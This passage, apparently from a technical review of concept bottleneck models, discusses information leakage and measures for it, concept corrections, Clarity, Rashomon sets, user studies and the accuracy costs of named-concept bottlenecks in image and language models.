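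Matching a teacher also copies its faults. If the teacher recognises polar bears by the snow, the search will favour a concept for snow. A weak teacher also limits accuracy. When Stammer and colleagues used a language model with no training on the medical task as the teacher, AnyBottle scored 43.8%. A linear predictor trained on the full dictionary with the correct answers scored 70.9%.

### How these loops differ from an RFM

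An RFM and an iterative CBM both fit a predictor and then use it to improve the features. An RFM uses the predictor's slopes, which can show what to emphasise even when every training prediction is correct, as in the star experiment. Ludan and colleagues' loop uses the predictor's errors, so it would have nothing to put in the prompt if the predictor classified every training text correctly.

An RFM can only make new features by reweighting and combining existing columns, but its formula is repeatable and needs no outside knowledge. A language model can propose a concept that no column records. In the readmission study, for example, doctors often mentioned substance dependence in their notes, but the hospital's tables rarely contained enough information to identify it. The proposals depend on the language model's knowledge, though, and can change from one run to the next.

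An RFM's features have no names, so the auditor has to interpret them after training. The language-model loops produce names first, and the auditor has to check whether the measured values match those names. AnyBottle selects features with a formula, as an RFM does, and then attaches names, which could be wrong even when the predictions are right.

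## Do the concepts mean what their labels say?

Even a well-chosen name can mislead an auditor, because the number attached to it may carry information that the name doesn't mention.

Suppose two equally common species both have brown wings, and a CBM has the concept "brown wings". Its encoder gives a score of 0.71 to every photograph of species A and 0.70 to every photograph of species B. Both scores round to 1, so the concept is always correct. But a label predictor that computes 1,000 × (score − 0.705) gets +5 for A and −5 for B, so it assigns 99.3% probability to the right species every time. To an auditor, the model would appear to tell the species apart by their brown wings, even though both species have them. The scores contain information about the species beyond whether its wings are brown, which researchers call leakage.

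Leakage can also make corrections backfire. The true value of "brown wings" is 1 for both species. If a person enters 1, the formula gives +295 and the model identifies every bird as species A.

A weight of 1,000 on one concept would look suspicious, but a model can spread the signal over many concepts. If 112 concepts each shift by 0.01, weights of about 9 have the same effect.

Joint training rewards this behaviour. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering species B's score from 0.71 to 0.70 adds 0.014 to the concept loss for each photograph of B, but the answer loss can fall from 0.69, the loss for a coin toss, to less than 0.01. The change can therefore reduce the total loss even if the concept loss counts ten times as much as the answer loss.

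### Why separate training does not fully prevent leakage

In May 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that a CBM's concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. They suggested training the encoder without reference to the final answer. A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained this way.

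The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false and should have been useless, but a sequential CBM got 69% of new digits right, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result occurs because the encoder's probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". An image that scores 0.05 therefore differs systematically from one that scores 0.02. The label predictor can learn which differences go with odd digits, although nobody trained the encoder to provide them.

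In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random ones. Each random concept divided the images into two groups according to a random weighted sum of each image's pixels. The table shows how accurately a predictor could tell odd digits from even ones. "Hard" concepts are true values of 0 or 1, and "soft" concepts are the encoder's scores.

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
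|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores gave higher accuracy every time, and the gap grew from 3 points to 14. But even with hard scores, 100 meaningless concepts gave 78% accuracy, so a CBM's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

Independent training reduces leakage because the label predictor isn't trained on the encoder's fractional scores, such as 0.71, so it can't learn to use extra information in them. Rounding the scores removes the fractions. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on two artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

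Rounding discards information about confidence, so a crest scored at 0.51 looks as certain as one scored at 0.99. It also leaves the encoder's mistakes in place. If the encoder wrongly detects a crest mainly for one species, a sequential label predictor can learn to use that mistake. The safest combination is therefore independent training with rounded scores, usually called a hard CBM.

### Measuring leakage

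Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define two scores for leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Both scores use mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, H, measures the uncertainty about a quantity before the other is known.

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a predicted concept ĉᵢ reveals about the answer y with what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

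CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

In the example above, the true value of "brown wings" is the same for both species, so knowing it doesn't help identify the species in the photograph. The predicted score is enough to identify the species with certainty, so CTL is 1, its maximum.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do:

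ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

ICL would be high if, for example, the "brown wings" score also depended on whether the bird had a crest. This can help a model, because the wing score still carries information about the crest when the encoder misses it. A model's overall CTL is an average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is an average over pairs of concepts.

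To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs with different amounts of leakage and replaced all their predicted concepts with the true ones. They compared each model's accuracy after this replacement with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The shortfall measures how badly a model responds to corrections. The table shows how strongly each leakage score and an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, correlated with this shortfall.

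| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, six versions | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Bird species | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the older measure on every dataset. But a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation between models, and 0.49 for about a quarter. The scores are useful for comparing designs, but on the one medical dataset they only weakly predicted how a model would respond to corrections.

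A model can have this problem even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. Two of the models, trained on pictures of coloured shapes, got every concept and every answer right. When all the true concepts were entered, one model's accuracy was still perfect, but the other's was 67 points below that of a predictor trained on those concepts. Their training differed only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

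A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept model, and an energy-based CBM scored almost zero on both. That model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not have improved its answers. An auditor therefore has to check that the answer depends on the concepts before relying on either score.

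### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues varied one part of the design at a time and found four main causes:

- **Too little weight on the concept loss.** Raising the weight reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. Above a weight of about 10, some models stopped learning the task properly or began to leak more.
- **Concept values that can hold too much.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit. Probabilities leaked more than binary values, and logits leaked more than probabilities.
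- **Missing concepts.** Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the models stored the missing information in the concepts that remained.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear predictor can't represent, joint training can store that combination in the concept scores. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

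Mahinpei and colleagues gave a clear example of a missing concept. The task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, using the concepts "first is positive" and "second is positive". Those concepts determine the answer only when both are true or both are false, so the best predictor using them alone would be right 75% of the time. A jointly trained CBM was right more than 90% of the time, and each of its two concept scores partly revealed whether the third number was positive. Adding an unlabelled third value to the bottleneck didn't solve the problem, because that value didn't reliably come to represent the missing concept.

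Auditors often prefer a linear label predictor because its weights are easy to read, but the fourth cause means that choosing one can make the concepts less trustworthy.

Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the concepts before training a CBM. A developer should train several label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If only the complex ones succeed, a linear predictor will probably cause leakage. If none succeeds, the concepts are incomplete, and the developer should add more or conclude that a CBM doesn't suit the task. For yes-or-no concepts, a hard CBM is safest. If developers need soft scores, they should set the concept loss weight fairly high, where CTL and ICL are lowest.

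### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives each concept far more room than a single score does. For "crest", the encoder produces a probability p and two lists of numbers, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The label predictor receives the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

To correct the concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, each list had 16 numbers. The encoder computes both lists from the photograph, so they can describe much more than a crest.

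These models are often about as accurate as end-to-end networks, and leakage seems to be a major reason. Parisini and colleagues found that a model's accuracy rose with how much its lists revealed about the answer, but was not clearly related to its concept accuracy. On the bird dataset, earlier researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts with almost no effect on accuracy, which should have dropped sharply if the model depended mainly on the named concepts.

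Increasing the weight on the concept loss didn't help either. It reduced leakage in the probabilities, but the lists revealed more about other concepts. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), the same change usually reduces interconcept leakage.

Developers often correct random concepts while training these models, so that the models respond well to corrections later. This can cause what Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. Suppose the photograph shows a cardinal, which has a crest. Training can make v⁺ contain a strong hint that the bird is a cardinal and leave v⁻ almost empty. Correcting "crest" to "present" then improves the prediction, but the improvement comes from the hint, which the encoder took from the photograph. The researchers found this effect on two of their five types of data.

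### Does correcting a concept give real control?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a value can predict a concept and also contain other information. Replacing the value can then erase some of that information, which the label predictor needs, or give the predictor a value it has never learned to handle.

Correcting concept values sometimes makes predictions worse. When *SL-CBM* (2026) entered true concept values on the bird dataset, its own model improved but two other kinds of CBM became less accurate. Independent training doesn't always prevent this. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and got slightly worse as corrections continued. Penalising the extra information can help. The models trained with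 such a penalty in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) became more accurate with each group of concepts the researchers corrected.

Corrections that make an ordinary CBM's predictions worse are strong evidence of leakage. Improvement is weaker evidence that the concepts match their labels, because concept embedding models can respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. Entering a false value is a harder test. If "crest" means crest, switching it on for a bird without one should move the prediction towards crested species, and by a similar amount in similar photographs.

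*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage may be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information but leaves each named concept in a separate place where a person can change it. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss for the error in the model's answer when every concept is set to its true value.

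He tested the idea on the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, which also had a side channel of 500 unnamed values, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and it responded well to corrections. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds. Without the extra term in the loss, only 2.0 were the same.

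This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that an auditor can understand the leaky model. The 22 names don't explain the extra 26 points of accuracy, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, no model can fully explain its predictions. But a hard CBM's predictions depend only on its named concepts, so an auditor can account for every prediction, including the wrong ones. The choice between the two depends on whether the auditor needs a complete account of the model or just a reliable way to correct it.

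### Accurate, sparse and wrong

Leakage can go unnoticed in a concept that the model predicts correctly. A model can also reach the right answer using concepts that are plainly false. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) measured how often this happens in sparse CBMs, which use only a few concepts per image to shorten their explanations.

Their metric, also called Clarity, combines three numbers between 0 and 1. Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts the model leaves unused for an image. Precision (P) is the share of the used concepts that are really present according to human labels. Accuracy (A) is the share of correct answers. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

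Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't compensate for false concepts.

The table shows three of their models on the bird dataset, with 312 possible concepts. One used concept scores from a predictor trained on human labels, and the other two used CLIP scores.

| Source of concept scores | Correct species | Concepts used per photo | Share of those present | Clarity |
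|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 77.5% | about 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| CLIP, same selection method | 76.4% | about 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| CLIP, looser selection method | 83.2% | about 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |

The first two models are almost equally accurate and sparse, but more than four fifths of the concepts the CLIP model used were absent from the photograph. The most accurate model had the lowest precision. CLIP identified birds' attributes at close to chance, so its scores were useful for some other reason. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) suggests one. It proves that if a linear rule can separate the classes in an image model's internal representation, enough random concepts, whatever their names, will almost always preserve that separation.

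The usual measure of concept accuracy hardly reflects the difference, because it also gives credit for every concept the model correctly marks absent. The two sparser models scored 90.2% and 87.1%. In two example photographs, only 28 and 30 of the 312 concepts were present, so a model that marked every concept absent would have scored about 90% on them.

The comparison favours the trained predictor somewhat, since it learned from the same kind of labels that the researchers used to judge it. Some of the "false" concepts may also be correct but missing from the labels, because a single person annotated each photograph. These problems probably don't explain a gap as large as 54% to 18%.

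Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts that various models had used for 30 images and asked them to judge whether each model's answer was right. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and at 0.94 with precision alone, but with only one average per model, the difference may mean little. Trust had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy. People were therefore sensitive to false concepts, but they had little chance of detecting leakage in true ones, which Clarity doesn't measure either.

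### Equally accurate models that use different concepts

Even if every concept is correct, a CBM's explanation may be only one of many that fit the data equally well. Statisticians call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set.

In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find varied members of this set by training ten CBMs at once on top of a shared image network, each with a small number of its own adjustable weights. The training loss penalises both errors and similarity between the models' concept scores. They then keep the models whose combined error on concepts and answers is within 0.03 of a reference model's, or roughly 1.5 percentage points on each.

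To see how much the models differed, the researchers listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the distinct concepts across all the lists. If ten models all relied on the same concepts, the total would be 10.

| Dataset | Trained to differ | Different random seeds only |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59 | 43 |
| Everyday objects | 61 | 36 |
| Birds | 63 | 51 |
| Skin lesions | 57 | 36 |

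The right-hand column matters most for an audit because nobody tried to make those models differ, yet retraining from new random starting values changed many of their most important concepts. Among the models that were trained to differ, one identified a beaver by its lack of stripes and the fact that it doesn't fly, while another relied on its teeth and small size.

Some of this variety may come from leakage. The training penalty compares concept scores, so two models can satisfy it by assigning different scores even when they agree on whether a concept is present. Measuring CTL for each model would help separate real differences in reasoning from differences in the exact scores.

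An audit of one CBM is still valid for that CBM, which is the model people will use. But it can't show that beavers are recognisable mainly by their teeth, or that the next version will work the same way. A developer who retrains the model, even on the same data, needs to repeat the audit.

The choice between models can also affect fairness. Feng, Zhang and colleagues trained ten models, all about equally accurate, to detect wavy hair in photographs of faces. The models' rates of correct detection differed between younger and older people by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A developer could choose a fairer model, or whichever one has the most respectable-looking explanation. The researchers recommend fixing the selection rule in advance, applying it to held-out data, and reporting all the models. An auditor who receives a single model should therefore ask the developer how many others they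 trained and why they chose this one.

### Do concepts help people make decisions?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (September 2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether seeing and changing concepts helps people. Of the 705 participants left after exclusions, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species was in a photograph.

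Each person classified ten items, with one of four levels of support assigned at random. The CBM used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
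| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better on both tasks than people without support, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. Showing concepts helped most clearly on emails the model had misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

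About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. On the sparrow task, those who did change them were 86% accurate, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. However, the people who chose to experiment may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because leaving out the people who never changed a concept made no similar difference on the email task.

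The quality of people's corrections may explain why the tasks differed. On emails, participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts but also 9% of the right ones. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. At those rates, a person who sees 60 concepts, 12 of them wrong, would fix about 2.6 and spoil 4.3 on emails, but fix 4.0 and spoil 2.4 on sparrows. Experiments that replace every predicted concept with its true value leave out such mistakes, so they overestimate the control a person would have.

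The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers trained the two halves of the CBM independently, used yes-or-no concepts, and chose sparrow photographs in which all six features were visible. A model with soft scores and a hundred concepts would be harder to correct, and people might trust it less. Even with this simple model, participants who changed concepts rated its ability to outperform a novice lower than participants who saw only its answers did.

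## How much accuracy does a concept bottleneck cost?

A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when the correct label depends on something its concepts leave out. Suppose 100 bird photographs have the same concept values, but 70 show one species and 30 show another. A label predictor that receives only those values must give all 100 the same label, so it can be right about 70 at most.

On real data, this limit can be low. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained classifiers on the standard bird dataset, using only the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%. The annotations are noisy, so cleaner ones would probably raise the classifier's accuracy.

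The researchers also found that much of the extra accuracy comes from image regions outside the body part a concept refers to. When they restricted the image network to small patches, the accuracy of a probe predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Leakage can therefore make a bottleneck appear to lose little accuracy.

### When there is no cost

A bottleneck need not reduce accuracy if its concepts determine the answer and its label predictor can compute it from them. Debot and Marra tested this with models that add two handwritten digits, where the concepts identify the digit in each image. Flexible label predictors reached high accuracy from the concepts alone, but simple ones did not.

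Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right, because no weighted sum separates the two "yes" cases from the two "no" cases. Choosing a linear predictor because it is easy to read can therefore reduce accuracy even when the concepts fully determine the answer.

Concept labels can also improve training, since they give the encoder more to learn from than the final answer does. This may be why the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in Koh and colleagues' work on knee X-rays. A developer can also choose concepts that predict the answer well, as Stammer and colleagues did with AnyBottle, which lost little or no accuracy on images.

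### Recent measurements

Three studies compare bottlenecks with opaque models built on the same image network. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used concepts that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extracted concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, then used GPT-4.1 to name and label them. They tested on the full ImageNet and on images of birds and skin lesions. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, graded pain in sheep using eight facial states from a veterinary scale.

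| Dataset | Opaque baseline | Bottleneck | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 91.3% | 82.3% | 4,751 |
| ImageNet-100, with distillation | 91.3% | 85.5% | 4,751 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 2,648 |
| CUB birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 278 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 73 |
| Sheep pain | κ = 0.609 | κ = 0.524 | 8 |

The percentages are accuracies. Cohen's κ measures agreement with the true pain levels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the three bottlenecks from De Santis and colleagues, about five concepts account for 95% of each decision.

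#### Distillation from an opaque teacher

Distillation trains one model to copy the outputs of another, called the teacher. Tapli and colleagues used the opaque classifier as the teacher and trained the bottleneck's label predictor on both the labels and the teacher's outputs. A photograph might be labeled only "wolf", but the teacher might give 70% to "wolf" and 25% to "husky", which also shows how alike the two look.

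Distillation recovered 3.2 of the 9.0 points lost on ImageNet-100. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the bottleneck scored 33.6% and the opaque model 47.3%, and distillation recovered only 1.8 points of that gap. Distillation changes how the label predictor uses the concept scores, but it can't supply information that the scores lack. Tapli and colleagues caution that distilled bottlenecks may rely on leakage, and they leave that question for future work.

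Part of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-100 came from making predictions depend on what the concepts mean. In many recent CBMs, the concept encoder is a linear layer on top of a frozen image network, and the label predictor is a second linear layer. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so training can produce an ordinary classifier regardless of what the concepts are called. A bottleneck like this scored 88.0%, and still scored over 85% when Tapli and colleagues replaced its concepts with random strings of letters.

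They then put a nonlinear step inside the encoder, which lowered accuracy to the 82.3% in the table. With this step and distillation, switching to random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would score 1%, so much of even this model's accuracy doesn't depend on what its concepts mean.

The loss also depends on which models the developer combines. The figures in the table use concept scores from SAIL, a model that compares images with text. With scores from SigLIP, a similar model, the bottleneck reached 90.1%, 1.2 points below the opaque classifier. Also switching to a stronger image network raised this to 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for the opaque version. Upgrading the image network therefore gained more accuracy than removing the bottleneck would have.

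But SigLIP's smaller loss in accuracy may not mean better concepts. Tapli and colleagues expect a model's scores for each image to concentrate on a few concepts when the concepts are relevant. SAIL's scores were much more concentrated for relevant concepts than for terms from Roman law, while SigLIP's were almost equally spread out for both.

### Pain in sheep

The sheep study is small, with 334 photographs of animals in no pain, 126 in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain. Its concepts are states such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán divided the photographs into five folds and tested each model on every fold in turn. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across folds.

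| Model | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque encoder | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% ± 2.3 |
| Residual-attention model | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% ± 3.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% ± 3.4 |

A model that always answered "no pain" would be 69% accurate but have a κ of 0, so κ is the better measure here. The bottleneck's κ is 0.085 below the opaque encoder's, but the spreads overlap, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't claim that the individual differences are significant. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

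The residual-attention model adds text descriptions of the clinical signs to its image features. Removing a description changed the score for the predicted pain level by only about 0.0001, even though the model's attention weights look like an explanation. The bottleneck had a lower κ, but its explanation described what its label predictor used.

Pooled over all eight concepts, concept accuracy was 80.1%. Always naming the most common state for each part of the face would score higher, at 86.9%. The figures for single concepts are more informative than this pooled figure.

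| State | Share of that body part | Cases the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose, shallow U | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose, shallow V | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose, extended V | 0.3% | 0% |

The model had learned something about the rarer ear and eye states, which indicate pain, but very little about noses. The extended V is the most severe nose state and occurs only once in the dataset. In 12 photographs the researchers examined, the model assigned it to six of 11 noses, all of them relaxed, and used it as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The pooled figure does not show which concepts were useful and which failed, so Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán recommend reporting how often a model finds each state and how common that state is.

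Good pain grading didn't require meaningful concepts either. When the researchers trained the bottleneck without concept labels, κ stayed about the same, at 0.528, but concept accuracy fell to 10.9%.

The model mixes information between the eyes, ears and nose before it scores the concepts. They also found that removing this step raised concept accuracy from 80.1% to 91.1% but lowered κ from 0.524 to 0.446. Mixing helps the model judge the whole face, but it also makes an eye's score depend partly on the ears.

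### Letting other information through

Side channels and concept embeddings can bring a model close to an opaque network's accuracy even if the list of concepts is poor, because they give the predictor information that the listed concepts leave out.

The named concepts then explain less of each prediction. In the CUB audit, the researchers could not reconstruct a concept embedding model's predictions from its concept scores, because some of the information about species was only in the embeddings. Covering the body part that a concept described also barely changed the scores.

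The extra information does not always help with new cases either. In *Measuring What Matters*, one task required knowing the shape of a robot's feet, which was missing from the list of concepts. A concept embedding model encoded foot shape even for types of robot absent from its training data, but in a form that a predictor fitted to familiar types could not use.

#### Measuring reliance on the side channel

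Debot and Marra measure this tradeoff with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). They run the model normally, then run it again with the side channel's values replaced by ones that don't depend on the input, such as their average over the training data. SIS is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. If replacing the values changes 400 of 1,000 answers, SIS is 60%. With 1,000 test inputs, the formula they use gives a 95% margin of error of about ±4.3 points, wider than the 2 points in their example.

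The training loss also includes a penalty for differences between the two runs. A larger penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts, so a developer can train several versions and choose how much accuracy to give up.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even flexible models on the digit-addition task, where the concepts were sufficient to predict the label. With the penalty, those flexible models stopped using the side channel and kept their high accuracy. Models with simpler label predictors could not be both highly accurate and independent of the side channel, because they used it to compute combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't represent.

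In a test on celebrity photographs, the loss of accuracy could be small even though the concepts were incomplete. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. For predicting whether a person was young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. It also made models' predictions change more when concepts were corrected.

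SIS counts only changed answers, so a side channel that raises the model's confidence in an answer from 51% to 99% doesn't change SIS. It also doesn't detect leakage within the concept scores. Debot and Marra limited this leakage by rounding each concept score to 0 or 1.

### Why more concepts can hide the cost

The experiments on leakage showed that a bottleneck with enough concepts can be accurate even if none of them means anything. Suppose an image network produces two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are the arbitrary mixtures 3a + b and a − b. Their sum is 4a, so a linear label predictor can recover a, and then b. It can therefore reproduce any linear classifier that uses a and b.

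Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. Suppose an opaque linear classifier uses d numbers from an image network, and a bottleneck replaces them with k random weighted sums. The average squared error in reproducing one of the classifier's outputs is then at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Here w is the classifier's list of weights and λ is the largest variance of the d numbers in any direction. For a network with 512 outputs, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero.

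Comparing a short list of concepts with a long one can reveal more about the lengths of the lists than about the concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, named concepts did about as well as an equal number of random ones. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on three datasets rose with the number of concepts and nearly levelled off at 300.

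#### Fixing the number used per decision

Srivastava and colleagues compare models at the same Number of Effective Concepts, the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. The next table shows accuracy when this average is five. VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from an object detector.

| Dataset | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
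| ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, random concepts averaged 62.0% accuracy with limits from five to 30, so a strict limit does expose most of their weakness there. It didn't on the bird dataset, where random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points. This is probably because the image network had already learned to tell bird species apart, so even a few random mixtures of its outputs were informative.

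VLG-CBM's own result on birds is also misleading. De Santis and colleagues point out that its detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept. If a concept's positive labels appear only on cardinals, learning the concept is almost the same as learning to recognise cardinals, whatever the concept is called. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM nearly matched the opaque model using only one or two concepts per decision. Accuracy dropped substantially when De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept across all classes.

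They also count the concepts used in each decision rather than limiting the number per class. A limit of five per class leaves a three-class model with at most 15 concepts, which may be too few if each class varies a lot. Their Number of Contributing Concepts is the fewest concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a decision, ignoring signs. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three cover 90% and the first four cover 96%, so the count is four. At three to five concepts per decision, their model clearly beat its random-word version on birds. Above about ten, the two performed similarly.

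When a concept bottleneck can use only a few concepts, some of the lost accuracy comes from using few features rather than from naming them. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) limited every bottleneck to about 30 effective concepts and found that an unrestricted opaque model was the most accurate on every dataset, but a sparse version of the opaque model also did poorly.

Showing an auditor only the five most important concepts doesn't replace limiting how many concepts the model uses during training. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed. For VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use five concepts per class, 0.12% changed.

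### What the concept labels cost

Labelling 112 concepts in the 4,800 photographs of a typical CUB training set takes about 540,000 judgements. De Santis and colleagues reduced this work by having GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 selected images per concept, in grids of 25. Labelling each concept took about two minutes and cost about $0.14, and naming it added $0.02. The total was roughly $12 for the skin lesions, $44 for the birds and $424 for ImageNet. Labelling every ImageNet photograph with VLG-CBM's object detector would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

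Debole and colleagues used the equivalent of 340 fully labelled images per dataset to limit the cost of expert labels. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, where 1 is perfect, for the best version of each approach.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | A few expert labels | All expert labels | Automatic labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.7% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.58 or less |
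| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| CUB birds | 7.0% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

On two datasets, a method using a few expert labels did slightly better than a standard CBM trained on all of them, perhaps because the two methods used different image networks. Rare concepts can still need many more images. In the sheep study, nearly 500 photographs contained only one example of the most severe nose state.

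Running a finished bottleneck can take almost no extra computation. The sheep bottleneck has 11.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the opaque encoder, and De Santis and colleagues need GPT-4.1 only during training. The method of Debole and colleagues runs a pretrained image encoder on every new image, though a developer could train a smaller model to copy its concept scores. Much more computation is needed when a large language model has to score every concept for each new input, as in the text bottleneck of Ludan and colleagues.

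## Can a capable language model be built around named concepts?

A bottleneck that needs a separate GPT-4 judgement for every concept is far too slow for a model that generates text word by word. CB-LLM, from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), computes its concept values inside the network. A short list of concepts can't determine the next word of a sentence, so CB-LLM also has a path without named concepts. Gao and colleagues explain that its developers used adversarial training to remove concept information from that path, training one network to detect the concepts and another to prevent their detection.

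Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies a similar idea on a much larger scale, with about eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it and point out that earlier concept lists, including CB-LLM's, each covered a single task, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology.

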